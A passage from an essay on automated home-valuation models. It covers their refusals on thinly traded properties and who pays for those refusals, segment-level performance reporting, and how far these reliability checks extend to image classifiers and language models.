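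When a model withholds a value because it has too little data, a vendor can unintentionally undo that safeguard by running another model. ICE, which sells several AVMs, offers in its brochure *Automated Valuation Models* to run them in sequence for the best hit rate or accuracy. If the first model returns nothing for a castle and the second returns a figure, the hit rate rises even though no additional castle sales support the figure. A lender should ask how accurate the later models are on homes for which the earlier ones returned no value.

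An appraiser who takes over a refused case should get the address, the nearest sales, their distances and the reason for the refusal. According to *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models (2023)*, European law and valuation standards let valuers use an AVM only if they can satisfy themselves and the client that its report is relevant. Information on the sales and the refusal would help them do so.

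### Who pays for the refusals?

Lenders measure the cost of refusals in appraisal fees, but for owners the cost depends on where the refused homes are. If the 50 refused homes in the table are scattered across a state, each owner is affected once. If they are all in the same few villages, people there pay $500 and wait for an appraiser every time they borrow. The fee is a larger share of small loans, which are common where homes are cheap. It is 1.7 percent of a $30,000 credit line but 0.17 percent of a $300,000 mortgage.

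Refusals could lead to more refusals. If slow loans discourage buyers in a village, fewer homes sell there, and next year's model has even less sales data.

A lender can soften this at little cost. Spread over all 1,000 requests, the 50 appraisals come to $25 each. The appraisals also add information exactly where it is missing, and Meyer and Pebesma suggest using their index to decide where to collect more data. (An appraisal is weaker evidence than a sale, especially in a thin market.)

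None of this happens unless someone sees the pattern. The European AVM Alliance's *Key Requirements to be fulfilled for AVMs receiving the "EAA AVM Label"* calls for performance reports that give both the error and the hit rate (the share of properties for which the model returns a value), broken down by all key dimensions. A similar report for US neighbourhoods would show whether models refuse to give a value more often in Black neighbourhoods.

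### What carries over to other predictive systems

These methods suit property valuation unusually well because an AVM has a modest number of features, each with a plain meaning, and home sales reveal many of its errors. Environmental mapping is similar in that a botanist can check a prediction by visiting the spot and counting the plants. The area of applicability therefore needs little change to work for houses, but it would need more for an image classifier or a language model.

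Reporting error by segment and testing on held-out groups should also work for any other system whose answers can be checked. An AVM tester holds out a district or a year, and a hospital could hold out another hospital's scans. Kmen and colleagues criticized random splits in Vienna, and Meyer and colleagues criticized them in South American plant surveys, which suggests the problem lies in the testing rather than in one kind of data.

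Checking support separately from confidence also seems to be a sound principle. The soil-mapping comparison treats them as separate questions, and Wu and colleagues list fraud, disease outbreaks and machine faults among the uses of novelty detection. But this recent work deals with tables and maps. Extending it to images and text requires further argument, and some of the tools don't work on those kinds of data.

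Distance is the first check to fail when a model uses photographs. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left may change almost every number in the file, though the picture looks the same. Engineers can instead measure distance between a network's internal features, as Meyer and Pebesma mention. However, the network learns those features from the training data, so this measure may miss a difference that never mattered in training, as with the farmhouse and its well. The 32 location features that Holvoet and colleagues learned from satellite images and map data have the same weakness.

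Reweighting breaks down as well. Suppose there are *d* independent bell-curve features and the new data shift each one by *δ* standard deviations. In a very large calibration set, the share that effectively counts is

*n̂*/*n* ≈ exp(−*d* × *δ*²)

When each of five features shifts by 0.2, 82 percent of the data still count, but the share falls below 2 percent when 100 features shift by the same amount. An image has many thousands of pixels. The formula exaggerates the loss for images because their pixels are far from independent, but estimating the weights is also much harder.

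For language models, the closest equivalent of a comparable sale may be a retrieved document. When a model answers from retrieved documents, a user can check how many there are, how old they are and how closely they fit the question. Five news sites that copied one press release are not independent sources, just as five flats in one building are not independent comparables. Without retrieval, the training text is usually too large or too secret for a user to search for near matches, and finding one wouldn't show that it contained the answer. If the same model gives the same answer ten times, that is weak evidence that the answer is right, as is agreement among the trees of one random forest, because the answers all depend on the same training data. Agreement between rival models trained on much the same text deserves only a little more trust.

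The sale price, which lenders can use to check a valuation, is the hardest part of this method to replace in other kinds of programs. If a program writes code, tests can expose many mistakes within minutes, and its developer can plot error against the share of tasks attempted, as a lender would. But when a program gives advice about a marriage or a career, there may never be a result to compare with its answer. The developer can still make it decline questions when support for an answer looks thin, but can't plot the curve that would show whether it declines the right ones. The person asking may also have no equivalent of an appraiser to turn to.
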